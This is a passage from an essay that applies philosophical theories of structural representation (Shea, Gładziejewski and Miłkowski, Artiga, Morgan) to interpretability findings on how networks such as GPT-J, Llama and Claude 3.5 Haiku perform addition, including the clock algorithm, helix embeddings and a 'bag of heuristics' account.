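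Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also show, in *Convergent Evolution*, that a network's number embeddings can have a strong wave at period 10 even when a probe can't read the last digit from them. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in many systems, including GPT-OSS, Llama-4, DeepSeek-V3, several language models that aren't transformers, and word embeddings that are years older. The same peaks appear in simple counts of how often each number occurs in text. They then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same ten billion tokens. The LSTM had the stronger wave at period 10, but a probe identified the last digit from its embeddings no better than by guessing. For the transformer, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

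This can happen because a peak at period 10 reflects only averages, such as a difference between the average position of the numbers ending in 7 and that of the numbers ending in 8. If the numbers ending in 7 scatter widely around their average, the two groups overlap and no simple method can separate them. Fu and colleagues name Nanda and colleagues among those who concluded too much from a spectrum. That seems a little harsh, since Nanda and colleagues also traced what the later parts of their network did with the waves. Similarly, the helix study took its candidate periods from a spectrum but tested the helix by patching.

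How numbers are split into tokens affects whether circles arise. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on addition. When numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit tokens, each token of the answer was a sum modulo 1000, apart from a possible carry. These networks reliably developed embeddings from which a probe could read residues modulo 2, 5 and 10. When numbers were below 1000 and every number and sum was a single token, the outcome depended on the training method and the random starting weights, and the probes stayed at chance. GPT-J also answered single-token sums in the helix study, so its circles probably come more from the text it was trained on than from anything those sums require.

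*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that does split numbers into digits, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. In the last layer, the activations from which the model produces each digit of the answer form ten clusters, one for each digit it might output. Each cluster divides further according to whether the column to the right passes on a carry of 0, 1 or 2. The model also seems to represent the carry as a continuous quantity, which the paper defines from the digits to the right. A value of 1.51, for example, means a carry of 1 plus about half the amount needed for another. The paper doesn't describe a helix for the whole number. But clusters by digit are to be expected in the last layer, where a model settles on its next token, and they don't rule out circles in earlier layers.

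*Close enough?*, an October 2026 study of multiplication errors, still cites the helix as what researchers have found about addition. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which follows multi-digit sums through the layers of LLaMA-3-8B, describes an unsettled dispute between the clock account and the view that models match patterns using rules of thumb.

### Llama's 28 neurons

The most direct follow-up to the helix study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), examined Llama-3.1-8B, the model that the helix study explained least. It traced addition to the MLP of layer 18. Patching could cleanly swap one of the two inputs just before that MLP, but just after it the inputs were no longer cleanly separable and the answer had begun to appear. About 0.2% of the MLP's neurons (28) write strongly to the directions that carry the sum, and silencing them cut the model's accuracy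 on sums from 95% to 24%.

The 28 neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, as in the helix formula, and also 20 and 50. Each neuron's activation rises and falls with its group's period, and the neuron adds an arrow to the circle of that period. The arrow lies along a fixed line, and the activation sets its length and which way it points. For 18 + 4, the arrows of the period-10 group add up to one that points at the position of 2, the last digit of 22. The short periods distinguish neighbouring answers. When Feucht and colleagues silenced only the two period-2 neurons, probability moved from the right answer to the numbers next to it, which have the opposite parity.

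Llama's gated neurons multiply two quantities, which is the operation missing from the account of GPT-J. In questions about the time of day, some neurons multiply a factor that depends on the starting hour by one that depends on the number of hours to add. In one neuron of period 5, the first factor responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 5. About 17 of the 28 neurons divide the work like this in questions about hours, weekdays and months. In plain sums, however, both factors of every neuron respond to both numbers, so the simple products in the trigonometric identities are still not visible. When only these 28 neurons were left working in that MLP, accuracy fell to 86%, mostly because of mistakes on sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the set is missing some neurons with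 long periods.

When asked for the month six months after August, Llama computes 6 + 8 = 14 at layer 18 with the same neurons and base-ten circles that it uses for plain sums, and later layers convert 14 into February. This is surprising because Llama also places the months on a circle of twelve, and turning that circle by half would be the more obvious method. When Feucht and colleagues pasted the activation from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. At the last token, where the addition happens, they could not reliably find a circle for the resulting month until layers 22 to 25, after the sum had appeared.

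## The view that the networks exploit the correspondence

On this view, an adding network represents numbers because its circles share a structure with arithmetic and the network uses that likeness to add correctly. The clock is the best test case because researchers understand Nanda and colleagues' small network in more detail than any language model. The likeness follows from the geometry of the circle, and few people would dispute it, but the claim that the network uses it is contested. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski both give conditions for using such a likeness. Their main example is the rat's brain, so applying their conditions to a network that adds takes some further argument.

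### Shea's conditions

An isomorphism is a one-to-one pairing that preserves structure. Shea, in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), argued that an isomorphism can help determine what something in a system represents only if the system uses the isomorphism. The book allows looser correspondences and explains what using one involves.

Let V be a relation among some vehicles and H a relation among some entities. There is a structural correspondence between V and H if some function *f* takes each vehicle to an entity in such a way that, for every pair of vehicles,

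V(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) ↔ H(*f*(*v*ᵢ), *f*(*v*ⱼ)).

The double arrow means that either both sides hold or neither does. On a map, V could be "within 5 cm of" and H "within 5 km of". Two vehicles may correspond to the same entity, as when a map marks one town twice. In a footnote, Shea extends the definition to operations and to relations among more than two things.

By this definition the jars on the shelf correspond to the railway, so Shea adds two conditions. First, the system's processing must be systematically sensitive to V, which means that later processing does the same thing whenever V holds, whichever vehicles it holds between. If V comes in degrees, the processing must vary with the degree. Second, H must be significant to the system. Its significance depends on the system's task functions, which are the outcomes that the system produces robustly and that learning, evolution or survival has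 stabilized. A correspondence that meets both conditions is exploitable.

The system exploits the correspondence if the correspondence helps explain how the system performs its task functions, through an algorithm that runs on the vehicles and the relation V between them. The explanation must also be direct. Suppose a rat's inner map happened to match differences in brightness better than it matched distances. Brightness could still explain the rat's route-finding only through its connection with places, so the map would be about places. If a correspondence meets all these conditions, then when V holds between two vehicles, this represents that H holds between the two corresponding entities.

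Shea excludes any relation between symbols that exists only because of how later processing reacts to them. For example, a later stage might work like a look-up table, with a separate response stored for each symbol. Two symbols with similar responses are then related, but the system doesn't use that relation for anything. The system can use a correspondence only if the relation between the symbols already exists before later processing responds to them.

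A system can have an obvious correspondence with something and not exploit it, as honeybees show. A bee that has found nectar performs a different dance for each direction, and similar dances go with similar directions. This helps, since a slightly wrong dance still sends other bees roughly the right way. But a bee that follows a dance flies where that dance directs it, without comparing it with other dances. Shea therefore denies that the bees exploit the correspondence between the relations among dances and the relations among directions. A structural representation has parts that the system uses together on a single occasion.

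### The rat's map and Camp's challenge

Some neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, fire only when a rat is in a particular place. These neurons, called place cells, don't make a map by themselves. The cells for neighbouring places are not next to each other in the brain, and a rat could use each cell on its own, for instance to learn that pressing a lever in the top-right corner brings food. But place cells also become connected as the rat explores, so that cells for nearby places tend to activate one another. When the rat is resting or about to set off, cells fire in sequences that match routes, often ones that end at food.

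Shea supposes that the rat runs through several of these sequences and follows the shortest. If so, V is the co-activation of place cells, H is the nearness of the places they stand for, and the part that picks the shortest sequence is sensitive to V. The correspondence helps explain how the rat reaches food from many starting points, so the co-activation of two place cells represents that their places are close together.

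The supposition matters here. John Krakauer, a neuroscientist who reviewed the book, doubted that the sequences cause the rat's choice of route. Shea (2022) accepts in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Author's Reply* that the evidence is not yet conclusive.

Elisabeth Camp, a philosopher who also reviewed the book, raised a problem that would remain even if the sequences did guide the rat. As Shea restates it, place cells could guide the rat in three ways. The brain might keep a list of pairs of places between which the rat has travelled, each entry like a short sentence. It might instead produce chains of firing and use the time between one cell's firing and the next as a measure of distance. Or activity might spread through the whole array, forming a single pattern that represents the layout of much of the rat's surroundings.

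Shea concedes that the list is consistent with much of the evidence in the book, and that it would not be a structural representation. Firing together may have caused the brain to add an entry, but afterwards the brain would consult the entry, not the firing. The chains do qualify as structural representations, because the brain would be using one relation in the same way in every chain. But Shea agrees with Camp that they don't deserve the name "cognitive map", which fits only the spreading pattern.

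An adding network that had memorised its addition table would be like the list, whereas the clock is closer to the chains. In any one sum, the clock activates two input points on each circle, and it handles every pair by the same rule. The embedding table contains all 113 points, but only as weights, and the network never activates them all together.

### The clock under Shea's conditions

In the clock with modulus 7 and one turn around the circle, the vehicles are the points that the network produces for the two numbers in a sum, and the entities are the residues from 0 to 6. Let V be the relation between two points whose angles add up to 102.9 degrees, ignoring full turns, and let H be the relation between two residues that add up to 2 modulo 7. V holds between the points for 5 and 4, for 6 and 3, and for 1 and itself, and each of these pairs adds up to 2 modulo 7. The other six angle totals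 correspond to the other six residues in the same way, so the clock meets the definition. The same is true for modulus 113.

The circle alone determines which pairs have the same total angle, regardless of how later layers respond to the points. Going from 5 and 4 to 6 and 3 moves one point a step forward and the other a step back. Any two pairs connected by equal and opposite turns like these have the same total.

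The network also needs a part that responds to the total. No single product in the trigonometric identities does this. The product of the two cosines is 0.20 for 5 and 4 but 0.39 for 1 and 1, and the product of the two sines is 0.42 for the first pair and 0.61 for the second. Subtracting the sine product from the cosine product gives −0.22 in both cases, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees. In Nanda and colleagues' network, certain directions in the MLP's activations combine the products in nearly these proportions. Along each of these directions, the activation is almost the same for all 113 pairs with the same total, and it changes smoothly as the total changes. This seems to be a clear case of systematic sensitivity.

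The final matrix alone would not be enough for the network to exploit the correspondence. It works from a single point, the one for the sum, as a bee follows a single dance. If the network had only this stage, its circles would be organised as the dances are, but nothing in it would be sensitive to the relation between two vehicles.

Shea's chapter includes an example that resembles the clock more closely than the rat does. The philosopher Robert Cummins imagined a toy car steered by a pin that runs along a slit in a card. The wheels pull the card through the car as it moves, so if the slit has the same bends as the track, the car gets round without any sensors. Shea treats each step as a computation that takes the car's starting position and the distance it has moved, and gets its new position by moving the pin a matching distance along the card. Shea adds a way of starting the pin in the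 right place and a task function of reaching the end of the track, and counts this car as exploiting the correspondence between distances on the card and distances on the track. If the car set the pin by constantly detecting its position, it would not be exploiting the correspondence. The clock similarly starts at the point for 5, moves on by the angle for 4 and arrives at the point for 2, without detecting a 2.

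A sceptic could also use one of Shea's examples against the clock. A person's eyes turn inward to focus on a nearby object. Suppose one firing rate in the brain tracks the angle of the left eye and another the angle of the right, and the brain uses the difference between the rates to guide a reach. Later processing depends on a relation between two vehicles, the firing rates, but Shea denies that this relation is a structural representation. The rates represent the directions of the eyes, and their difference represents the object's distance, which is a new fact and not a relation between the two directions. More generally, Shea holds that a step in a computation does not itself represent that a relation holds. The sceptic can say that the clock goes from a point for 5 and a point for 4 to a point for 2, and never represents that 5 + 4 leaves 2.

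The best reply is that adding up to 2 is a relation between 5 and 4 themselves. The two points are like dots on a map, and the MLP is like a reader who measures the distance between them and writes down "5 km". The reader produces the figure, but the distance was already on the map. On this reading, the clock exploits the correspondence and the total angle has content. Someone who regards the total as only an intermediate quantity, like the difference between the firing rates, would disagree, and Shea's text doesn't settle the matter.

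Shea also allows states to correspond to numbers. When a child learns to recite "one, two, three", the words come to stand in a new relation, in which each tends to bring on the next. This relation corresponds to the successor relation among numbers, and the child can use it in later thinking. It doesn't count against the clock that its circles formed during training, because Shea allows a correspondence to arise in the same process that stabilizes its use, and mentions neural network models as an instance. The verdict on the clock also depends on whether training gives a network the task function of adding.

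The correspondence doesn't have to be exact either. To choose between rival correspondences, Shea suggests asking which one's accuracy makes the most difference to success. By this test, a correspondence between nearness on the circle and nearness in size is a poor candidate. The network that adds modulo 113 adds correctly even though, at frequency 14, the neighbours of 20 on the circle are 12 and 28. Its answers would go wrong, however, if the angles failed to add up properly.

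### Similarity as a cause of success

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski hold that a system exploits a likeness when the likeness is a cause of the system's success. They use the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which, roughly, X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention on X alone would change Y. Here X is the degree of structural similarity between a vehicle and its target, and Y is the degree of success, such as how often a rat finds the food. If a rat exploits its inner map, then distorting the map should make the rat worse at finding food, to a degree that matches the distortion.

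Greater similarity increases success only up to a point. A map that reproduced every detail of a territory would be too cumbersome to use, and a statistical model that fits its data too closely predicts new data badly.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the rat's success has a stable connection with the similarity between its map and the maze, but not with the structure of the map alone. The map's structure explains what the rat does, but whether the rat succeeds also depends on the maze. The same change to the map could make the rat fail in one maze and do better in another, and it would make no difference if the maze changed to match. This is their reply to the objection that the map's structure causes the success and similarity adds nothing, since similarity can change only if the map or the maze does.

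We can't rebuild addition as we can a maze, but we can get the same effect by changing which number a token stands for. Suppose that in the clock with modulus 7, an experimenter gives each token the point that used to belong to three times its number. The token 5 moves to the old place of 1, because 15 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, and the token 4 likewise moves to the old place of 5. The network now answers 6 for 5 + 4, when the correct answer is 2. If we then use the token 5 to write the number 1 and the token 4 to write the number 5, but read the answers as before, 6 becomes correct without any change inside the network.

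The example also shows that a degree of similarity can cause success here only if we hold fixed which point goes with which number. Tripling every number leaves the pattern of sums intact, since 3*a* + 3*b* = 3(*a* + *b*). The rearranged circle therefore matches addition as perfectly as the old one did if we may pair its points with numbers afresh, yet the answers are wrong. On Shea's account, correlation fixes the pairing for the rat, because each place cell represents the place where it fires, and co-activation then adds the relations between places. In the clock, the embedding table fixes the pairing by giving a token the same point every time.

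### Artiga's ladder

Artiga argues in *Understanding Structural Representations* (2024) that philosophers have meant different things by "using a structural correspondence", and sets out five readings, each stricter than the last.

| Reading | What the correspondence must help explain or the system must have | Artiga's example | The clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles used | Success in using the separate vehicles | A cell in a cricket's ear that fires at a bat's ultrasound | Passes |
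| Relations used | Success in using relations among the vehicles | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar | Passes |
| Relation-sensitive part | A component that responds to the relation | Neurons that respond when two others fire in step | Passes in the small network |
| Rich operations | Several mathematical operations on the vehicles | An insect that compares a remembered view with the present one | Depends on what counts as an operation |
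| Off-line use | Processing that current input doesn't directly drive | A rat planning a route | Doubtful |

The loosest reading is no great achievement. Artiga agrees with Morgan and other critics that simple detectors satisfy it.

Artiga tests whether a system uses relations by imagining that they change while each vehicle keeps its link to its own target. The cricket's cell might fire fifty times faster when there is ultrasound than when there is none. If a drug made it fire a hundred times faster and the cell still fired on the right occasions, the cricket would escape as often as before, so the relation between the two rates doesn't matter. Now suppose someone shuffles the clock's points among the tokens. Every number still has its own point, and an observer could still tell from the activations which numbers were entered. But the network would get sums right only by chance, because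 it has one way of combining angles, which works only if the points are in the right arrangement. It has no stored response to each number that could move along with the number's point.

On the third reading, the attention heads and the MLP together are the part of the clock that is sensitive to the relation, and researchers can specify the direction in the MLP's activations that tracks the total angle. The case is weaker for language models, because neither Kantamneni and Tegmark, studying GPT-J, nor Feucht and colleagues, studying Llama, could isolate the products in the trigonometric identities for plain sums.

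Artiga borrows the idea of richness from the psychologist Randy Gallistel and calls a use rich if the system performs different mathematical operations on the vehicles. An insect that returns to food by comparing views may subtract one view from the other and take averages, which Artiga counts as rich. The clock is also rich by this standard, because it multiplies cosines and sines, subtracts the products and adds up scores from several circles. But in Shea's summary of Gallistel, a rich isomorphism has many operations that correspond to operations in the target, and the clock has only one. Adding angles corresponds to adding residues, but multiplying two cosines doesn't correspond to anything in the sums. A network that also used the same circles to subtract, by turning backwards, would come closer to meeting this second standard.

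Off-line use is the hardest reading for a network that only answers prompts to satisfy. A resting rat can run through routes that it isn't taking. The small network does nothing between prompts, and within a run everything that happens follows from the tokens it has just received. Numbers never act on anybody's senses, so a sum is always about something absent. If that were enough for off-line use, a pocket calculator would also be working off-line, and the test would exclude very little. Llama's answer to the question about August is a better candidate. The prompt contains a 6 but no 8, so the model has to supply the second number itself before adding, but the prompt still sets off the whole process.

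Krakauer objected to Shea's book on these grounds, arguing that real representation needs some kind of model that is decoupled from current input. By that standard the small network has no representations. Shea replies that off-line use makes representations easier to recognise but isn't required for representation. On his account, the rat's planning involves representations because its brain computes over internal states to perform a task function, and simpler systems do that without any off-line activity.

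Gładziejewski and Miłkowski don't insist on off-line use either, but they think a structural representation has to be an internal source of control. They compare two people crossing a city. One knows the route and reacts to landmarks, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. The other follows a satellite navigation system, so her choices depend on what happens inside the device as well as on the streets. A system that relies on detectors is like the first person, because its surroundings determine what it does next. The way a system updates a structural representation depends partly on how the representation is set up.

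The clock may have control from within, but only over the step from two numbers to their sum. The points for 5 and 4 are reactions to tokens, but no 2 comes in from outside, and the network's weights determine how it gets from the first two points to the third. The network needs a prompt to start, but that is no objection, since a navigation system also needs someone to enter a destination. However, a navigation system keeps working as the traveller moves, and its forecasts can turn out wrong and need correcting. In the clock, each circle takes one step and the run is over. The same two tokens always lead to the same step, so it is hard to say how this differs from an elaborate reaction to a pair of tokens.

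Artiga doubts that, on any of the five readings, exploiting a structure is what makes something a clear case of representation. The looser readings also apply to very simple mechanisms. The stricter ones require additional features, and those features might be what makes something a clear case. Off-line use, in particular, would be a good reason to speak of representation whether or not a structural correspondence was involved. Artiga also suspects that the additional features don't naturally occur together. This fits the clock, which has a part that is plainly sensitive to a relation between vehicles but has no off-line activity.

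## The view that the networks detect residues and look answers up

An adding network may not use the shape of its circles. Each point could be a label for one residue, and later layers could store an answer for each pair of labels, as an addition table modulo 7 has a 2 where the row for 5 meets the column for 4. The points would then be detectors, states that are useful only because they reliably occur under a certain condition, and any other set of distinct labels would work as well. Some philosophers hold that structural representations are never more than detectors. Some researchers have found collections of simple rules inside language models that add.

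### The thermostat

The standard example of a detector is the strip of two bonded metals inside an old thermostat. The metals expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as the room warms, and at some point it switches the furnace off. The strip's shape at 33 degrees is also closer to its shape at 34 than to its shape at 17, so it has a structural correspondence with temperature as well as a reliable link to it. As Gładziejewski and Miłkowski explain, Morgan concludes from cases like this that detectors and structural representations are the same thing. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, lists Nirshberg and Shapiro, and an earlier paper of his own, on Morgan's side.

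One argument on this side uses a spring scale. A spring that stretches by a centimetre for every full gram, ignoring fractions, mirrors weight a little coarsely. A spring that responds only to every second gram mirrors it more coarsely, and the steps can be widened until the spring moves only once, at 100 kilograms. That last spring is just a switch that detects heavy things, yet the likeness to weight did not disappear at any step. Similarly, an oil light on a dashboard measures something just as a fuel gauge does, but with two readings instead of many.

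Stricter definitions don't obviously separate structural representations from detectors. Gallistel requires a likeness that guides behaviour and is sustained by a causal link. The philosopher Fred Dretske, who defended detectors as representations, requires a reliable link that guides behaviour because it is reliable. The daily rhythm inside most living things, which daylight keeps in step with the Earth's rotation, seems to meet both definitions.

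The critics disagree about what follows if detectors are structural representations. Perhaps an oil light does represent something. But anyone convinced that a detector is just a link in a chain of causes, like the handle of a tap, will say the same of structural representations, including the circles in a network.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski defend the distinction with the example of an altered thermostat. Suppose someone changes the strip so that its shape at 33 degrees is closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34. The thermostat works as before, as long as the strip always takes the new shape at 33 degrees and that shape puts the furnace in the right state for that temperature. The match between the order of the shapes and the order of the temperatures therefore contributed nothing to how the thermostat worked, whereas a map with its places scrambled would be useless.

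The critics reply that the altered strip still mirrors temperature, though less obviously. If a grid of cells that shows a square is laid out in one long row, the row no longer looks like a square, but a system that reads it by the right rule can still recover one. The strip would likewise mirror temperature for anyone who had the right rule for reading it. But if any rule were allowed, the jars on the shelf would mirror the railway too. The rule for the strip exists only in how the rest of the thermostat responds to each shape, and Shea excludes relations of that kind.

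The spring argument shows that detectors resemble their targets, which defenders of the distinction between detectors and structural representations can accept. A scale uses one reading at a time, however fine its markings, whereas the clock algorithm computes its answer from two points together.

Part of the disagreement may come from the phrase "structural representation", which according to Facchin covers four things. One is a map, a single vehicle whose parts mirror the parts of its target. The clock has no such vehicle, since no single run activates the whole circle. Another is a simulation, an idea Facchin takes from Cummins. If one state of a computer stands for a shop's stock and another for what the shop has sold, subtracting the second from the first produces a state that stands for what is left. The clock simulates addition in this sense, because it goes from the points for 5 and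 4 to the point for 2. But so does a printed table, or any other device that always gives the right sum, so anyone who thinks the geometry matters needs a stricter idea than simulation.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models do arithmetic by a general method or from memory. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which are also in the helix study, and Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. The prompts were short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, such as "226 - 68 =", with numbers up to 300.

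Most of the paper concerns Llama3-8B. The researchers replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from another, randomly chosen problem. Most of the MLPs mattered, but only a few attention heads did, and each of those copied information from one position to the last one. When everything outside this set was fixed at its average activation, the score of the right answer kept 96% of its strength on average. In the MLPs from layer 16 onward, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

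Nikankin and colleagues then plotted the activation of each of these neurons for every pair of numbers, and many of the plots show recognisable patterns. One neuron fires for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68. Others fire when one of the numbers is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder on division, when the digits fit a pattern such as a 1 in the hundreds and a 2 in the units, or when the two numbers are equal. Neurons that respond to both numbers tend to raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern, while those that respond to only one number often supply information to later layers. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb, and treat the Fourier features of Zhou and colleagues as one part of it.

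An automatic procedure sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types like these. When the researchers silenced all neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems covered by that type's rule fell by about 29 points from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. The drop was limited partly because each problem fits several rules, and neurons for the other rules still promoted the right answer. In Pythia, silencing 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the problem, brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they examined. They found no sign that Pythia switched methods, as the small network did when it moved from memorising to the clock, though they looked only at stages when the model could already do arithmetic fairly well.

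This is good evidence that the neurons matter, but the bag of heuristics isn't a lookup table. If a lookup table gives a wrong answer, an entry is missing or wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B gets right with 50 that it gets wrong. On average, the ones it gets wrong had more matching neurons but slightly less total support for the right answer. The researchers place the mechanism somewhere between an algorithm and memorisation.

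The sorting procedure also can't distinguish a neuron that follows a rule from one that follows a smooth wave. To decide whether a neuron fires for results that end in 2, it counts the problems with such results, takes the same number of problems that activate the neuron most, and accepts the neuron if the two lists overlap by at least 60%. A neuron that follows a wave of period 10 with its peak at 2 would get a perfect score, although its activation for results ending in 1 or 3 would be 81% of the peak. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the important neurons in GPT-J with waves of this kind, so many of the same neurons could fit both descriptions.

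A rule about the result also does not explain how a neuron can respond to the result. Nikankin and colleagues chose the layers for this analysis by training probes to find where the right answer can be read from the activations, which for GPT-J is from layer 17 onward. Kantamneni and Tegmark place the step that builds the sum in layers 14 to 18, so most of the GPT-J neurons in the bag of heuristics come after the step that the clock algorithm is supposed to explain. The evidence on GPT-J is also narrow, because the model answered only 23% of these additions correctly and most of the analysis uses only problems that a model gets right.

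### Last digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Something closer to a real table appears in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* using circuit tracing, a method described in *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers train a more interpretable component to imitate a model's MLPs, then substitute it for them to create a replacement model. The component's units are called features, and ideally each responds to one recognisable thing. The researchers trace which features influence which others on a given prompt, then suppress or strengthen some of them to check whether the effects are as expected.

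A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature that is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and that favours answers ending in 5. A review of *Circuit Tracing* reports this feature in the sum 36 + 59 = 95, along with features that respond to a property of one input number and others that respond to a property of the sum. According to *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the same research, some features concern only the last digit, some an exact range and some a rough range.

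A table for adding last digits needs 100 entries, or 55 if the order of the two numbers doesn't matter, whereas a table of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 needs 10,000. Combining the last digit of the sum with a rough estimate of its size can give the full answer. The review of *Circuit Tracing* mentions a feature for sums of about 92. If the last digit is 5 and the sum is about 92, the answer is more likely to be 95 than 85 or 105, and the network doesn't have to carry a one.

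The helix in GPT-J divides a sum in much the same way. Its circle of period 10 gives the last digit, while the line and the circle of period 100 give the size. On the helix account, the model gets a final 5 from a 6 and a 9 by adding two angles, while on the lookup account, it has a stored response to that pair.

The method may favour the lookup account, because the features belong to the replacement model. Even if the real MLPs add angles on a circle, a replacement component whose units each respond to one recognisable thing might have to describe the circle in pieces, with a unit for each last digit or each pair of last digits. Suppressing one of these units would then change the answer in the expected way, whether the model itself uses a table or a circle.

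### Shuffling the points

Suppose that an experimenter does a small version of the shuffle in Artiga's test, swapping the points for 3 and 5 in the clock with modulus 7. Given 5 + 4, the network now adds the angles for 3 and 4 and answers 0 instead of 2. It gets 27 of the 49 possible sums right. These are the 25 that involve neither 3 nor 5 and the two that involve both, where the swap makes no difference. Facchin's *Neural Representations Unobserved* distinguishes two ways to spoil a map. One dot can stand for both Paris and Rome, or Rome can appear north of Paris. The swap is like the second, because each number still has its own point but two of the points are in the wrong places.

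But a table that stored an answer for each pair of points would get the same 22 sums wrong, because the point for 5 would now retrieve the row for 3. Any consumer makes mistakes if someone swaps the codes it reads without changing the consumer to match, so the loss of accuracy doesn't show that the consumer was using the geometry.

The difference appears when the experimenter is allowed to repair the consumer by reassigning its stored responses. With a table, swapping the headings 3 and 5 on both the rows and the columns makes every sum right again without changing any of the 49 entries. The same kind of repair works after any shuffle.

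The clock has no row for each number. What it does store separately is a direction for each candidate answer, in its final matrix. After the swap, 5 + 4 and 1 + 6 end up at the same place on the circle, although one should give 2 and the other 0, so no reassignment of the directions can make both right. There are 5,040 ways to arrange seven numbers on seven points. Reassigning the directions can rescue only 42 of them, those one gets by multiplying every number by the same factor and then turning the whole circle. In these arrangements, pairs with the same sum still have the same total angle. (Choosing a different frequency is a rearrangement of this kind, which is why a network can add with any of them.)

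The thermostat seems to belong with the table, but only because Gładziejewski and Miłkowski allow the thermostat to be repaired too. In an ordinary thermostat, the furnace switches when the strip bends past a certain point, so a single threshold works for every temperature. If someone scrambles the shapes and leaves the switch alone, the furnace may run at 33 degrees. The scrambled thermostat works only if the switch has a separate response to each shape. Their example shows that a thermostat can work without the likeness if someone also rebuilds the switch.

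A sceptic can ask for the same allowance for the network. If the later layers were retrained after the shuffle, they would probably learn to add again, so the network never needed that particular circle. This is plausible, but it matters how they would relearn. They could memorise the answers and then do badly on pairs they hadn't seen, as the small network did before it learned the clock. They could move each point back to its proper place and then add angles, which would restore the circle one layer later. The embedding already arranges the tokens in this way, although their labels have no order. Or the layers could learn a method that doesn't use circles. The retrained network would then no longer exploit the correspondence, but that wouldn't show that the original network didn't.

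The definition of causation that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski use also supports keeping the consumer fixed, because it requires an intervention on one variable and no other. Retraining changes the consumer as well as the points. Whether a network exploits a correspondence depends on the consumer it has, just as the stationmaster's daughter uses the jars even if she could have learned the stops from a list. But a table also fails when its points are changed and its consumer is kept fixed, so this test alone can't establish exploitation. We also need to know whether the consumer applies one rule to all pairs or has a separate response to each. The clock and the table clearly differ in this respect.

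### Where each account fits in a language model

Researchers have a weaker understanding of the components that use number representations in language models, and the evidence varies from one stage of a sum to the next. The helix describes the number tokens better than arbitrary labels would, because numbers ending in 3 fell into place on a circle fitted without them, and arbitrary labels would have no reason to do so. However, there are detectors at this stage too. In the first MLP of Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron that fires for numbers ending in 8, which would fit a circle of period 10, and another that fires for numbers near 17 or 170. Neither the helix's circles nor its line puts 17 close to 170, so the second neuron seems to respond to the written digits.

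The heuristics best explain the late layers, where neurons raise the scores of answers in a certain range or with a certain last digit. This is compatible with the view that the network exploits the correspondence, because these layers work from an existing representation of the sum. The heuristics also extend to operations that the helix handles poorly, such as division, though about 45% of the important neurons for each of the four arithmetic operations are unique to it.

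The dispute is therefore mainly about the middle layers, where the network combines two numbers into one. The Haiku feature for 6 and 9 is the clearest evidence for lookup at this stage. The neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B fit neither account neatly. The neuron that combines multiples of 5 with a remainder of 1 in questions about the time of day looks much like a single cell in a table of remainders. But it only contributes an arrow to a circle, and no neuron in the group supplies the answer alone. In plain sums, neither the cells of a table nor the products used in the clock method are visible.

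## The view that these are representations only in the mathematician's sense

In mathematics, a representation maps the members of a group to matrices, whether or not anyone uses the matrices for anything. The clock's circles fit this definition exactly. A sceptic could therefore accept everything researchers have found in adding networks, agree that the networks contain representations in this sense, and still deny that any state in them is about a number.

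### Groups and their matrices

A group is a collection with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the same collection. When three or more members are combined in a given order, it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair is combined first. One member, like 0 in addition, leaves every member it is combined with unchanged, and each member has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers from 0 to 6 form a group under addition modulo 7, where 2 is the inverse of 5 because 5 + 2 leaves remainder 0. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards also form a group, in which combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters. With four cards, swapping the first and third and then reversing the row turns 1 2 3 4 into 4 1 2 3, while reversing first and then swapping gives 2 3 4 1.

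A group representation is a function ρ that gives each member an invertible square matrix, so that for every pair

ρ(*a* ⋆ *b*) = ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*),

where ⋆ is the group's rule for combining. Combining two members and looking up the matrix of the result gives the same matrix as looking up both and multiplying.

For modular addition, *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) uses matrices that rotate a plane. With modulus 7, the matrix for *k* has top row cos(2π*k*/7), −sin(2π*k*/7) and bottom row sin(2π*k*/7), cos(2π*k*/7).

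| | Matrix for 5 | Matrix for 4 | Their product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | −0.22, 0.97 | −0.90, 0.43 | −0.22, −0.97 |
| Bottom row | −0.97, −0.22 | −0.43, −0.90 | 0.97, −0.22 |

The top left entry of the product is found by multiplying the top row of the first matrix by the left column of the second, entry by entry, and adding: (−0.22)(−0.90) + (0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22. This calculation uses the clock's identity for the cosine of a sum, and the one for the bottom left entry uses the identity for the sine. The product is the matrix for 2, which turns the plane by 102.9 degrees. The left column of each matrix holds the two coordinates that the clock uses for that number, so the circle and the matrices carry the same information.

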